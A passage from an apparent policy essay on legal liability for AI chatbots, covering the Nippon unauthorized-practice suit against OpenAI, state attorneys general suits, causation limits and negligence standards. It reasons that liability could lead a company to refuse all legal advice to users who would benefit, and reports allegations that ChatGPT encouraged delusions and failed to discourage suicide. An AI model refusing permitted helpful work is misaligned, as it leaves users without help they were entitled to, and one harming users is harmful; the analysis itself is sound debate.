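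OpenAI asked the court in May to dismiss the Nippon case, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law, according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026). The first point is weak taken alone, since the law on unauthorized practice exists to stop people who are not lawyers from practising law. The second is stronger, because OpenAI can say that Dela Torre represented herself, which is legal, and used software to do it. But LegalZoom's customers also represented themselves, and a Missouri court let most of their case proceed. OpenAI's motion was still undecided when Jetstream Security wrote about it, and no ruling seems to have followed.

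To succeed on its claim that OpenAI interfered with the settlement, Nippon must show under Illinois law that OpenAI knew of the agreement and intentionally induced Dela Torre to break it. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT was "aware" of the agreement, presumably because its terms came up in the conversation. But OpenAI's employees may not have known about it, and a court would have to decide whether text in a chat counts as the company's knowledge.

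The case also fits poorly with licensing law, which is meant to protect clients. Here the client's opponent is suing over its own legal bills, and the client may have been quite satisfied with the help. If Nippon won on this theory, an AI company would have reason to worry about being sued by the opponent of any user who goes to court alone, including the tenant's landlord.

State governments have taken a broader approach. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states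 on policies for the whole industry.

These complaints allege both harm and deception. The deception claim resembles a false-licence claim, except that the alleged falsehood is that a product is safe. It has a practical advantage, because an attorney general can usually challenge a misleading statement without proving how each customer was injured. But "safe" is much vaguer than "licensed", so a court would have to decide how safe OpenAI led people to think ChatGPT was and compare that with how it behaved across a vast number of conversations.

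### Where liability falls short

Many individual claims will fail because the claimant can't prove causation. Suppose 100 tenants with similar cases get the same wrong answer about their eviction notices, and 80 lose their homes, when only 60 would have done so without the answer. The answer caused 20 of the 80 losses, so the chance that it made the difference for any one of those tenants is 25%. A civil court normally requires more than 50%, so any tenant without better evidence about their own case will lose the claim. Many states let patients recover for a lost chance of survival or cure, but courts have mostly confined that rule to medical malpractice.

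Conversations with an AI system leave a written record that can support a user's claim, but the record may also hurt it. In the Oxford experiment by Bean and colleagues, people often left out important symptoms, and a company would blame a bad outcome on the omission. For smaller losses, a lawyer would cost more than the claim is worth.

Lawsuits are also slow. Nine months after Nippon sued, the court does not appear to have decided whether the case can go ahead. OpenAI has released several new models in that time, so any judgment will concern a product that few people still use. Compensation cannot undo a missed deportation deadline or a death, although the prospect of paying it may make a company more careful.

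The prospect of liability can also make a company too careful. Suppose 1,000 tenants ask about their notices, and the answers save 950 of them $200 each but cost the other 50 $2,000 each. The tenants gain $90,000 overall. The company earns perhaps a few dollars from those conversations, and would owe $100,000 if it had to pay for every loss. Even if only one injured tenant in ten sued successfully, it would owe $10,000. It would do better to refuse all 1,000, since the tenants who would have benefited could not sue over the refusal.

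A negligence standard weakens this incentive, because a company is not liable for mistakes that reasonable care would not have prevented. Courts would have to decide what reasonable care means for a chatbot, which would probably take many years. A legislature could speed that up by setting targets for harmful answers and wrongful refusals.

So far the threat of lawsuits does not seem to have made the big assistants withhold legal advice. In November 2026, eight months after Nippon sued, Escher and colleagues found that newer models gave more legal advice than older ones. The large developers may expect to win, or may think they can afford the damages. A small firm that sells an AI adviser on evictions could not survive a $10 million judgment, so it has more reason to withhold advice or leave the market. Its customers would probably ask a general-purpose assistant instead.
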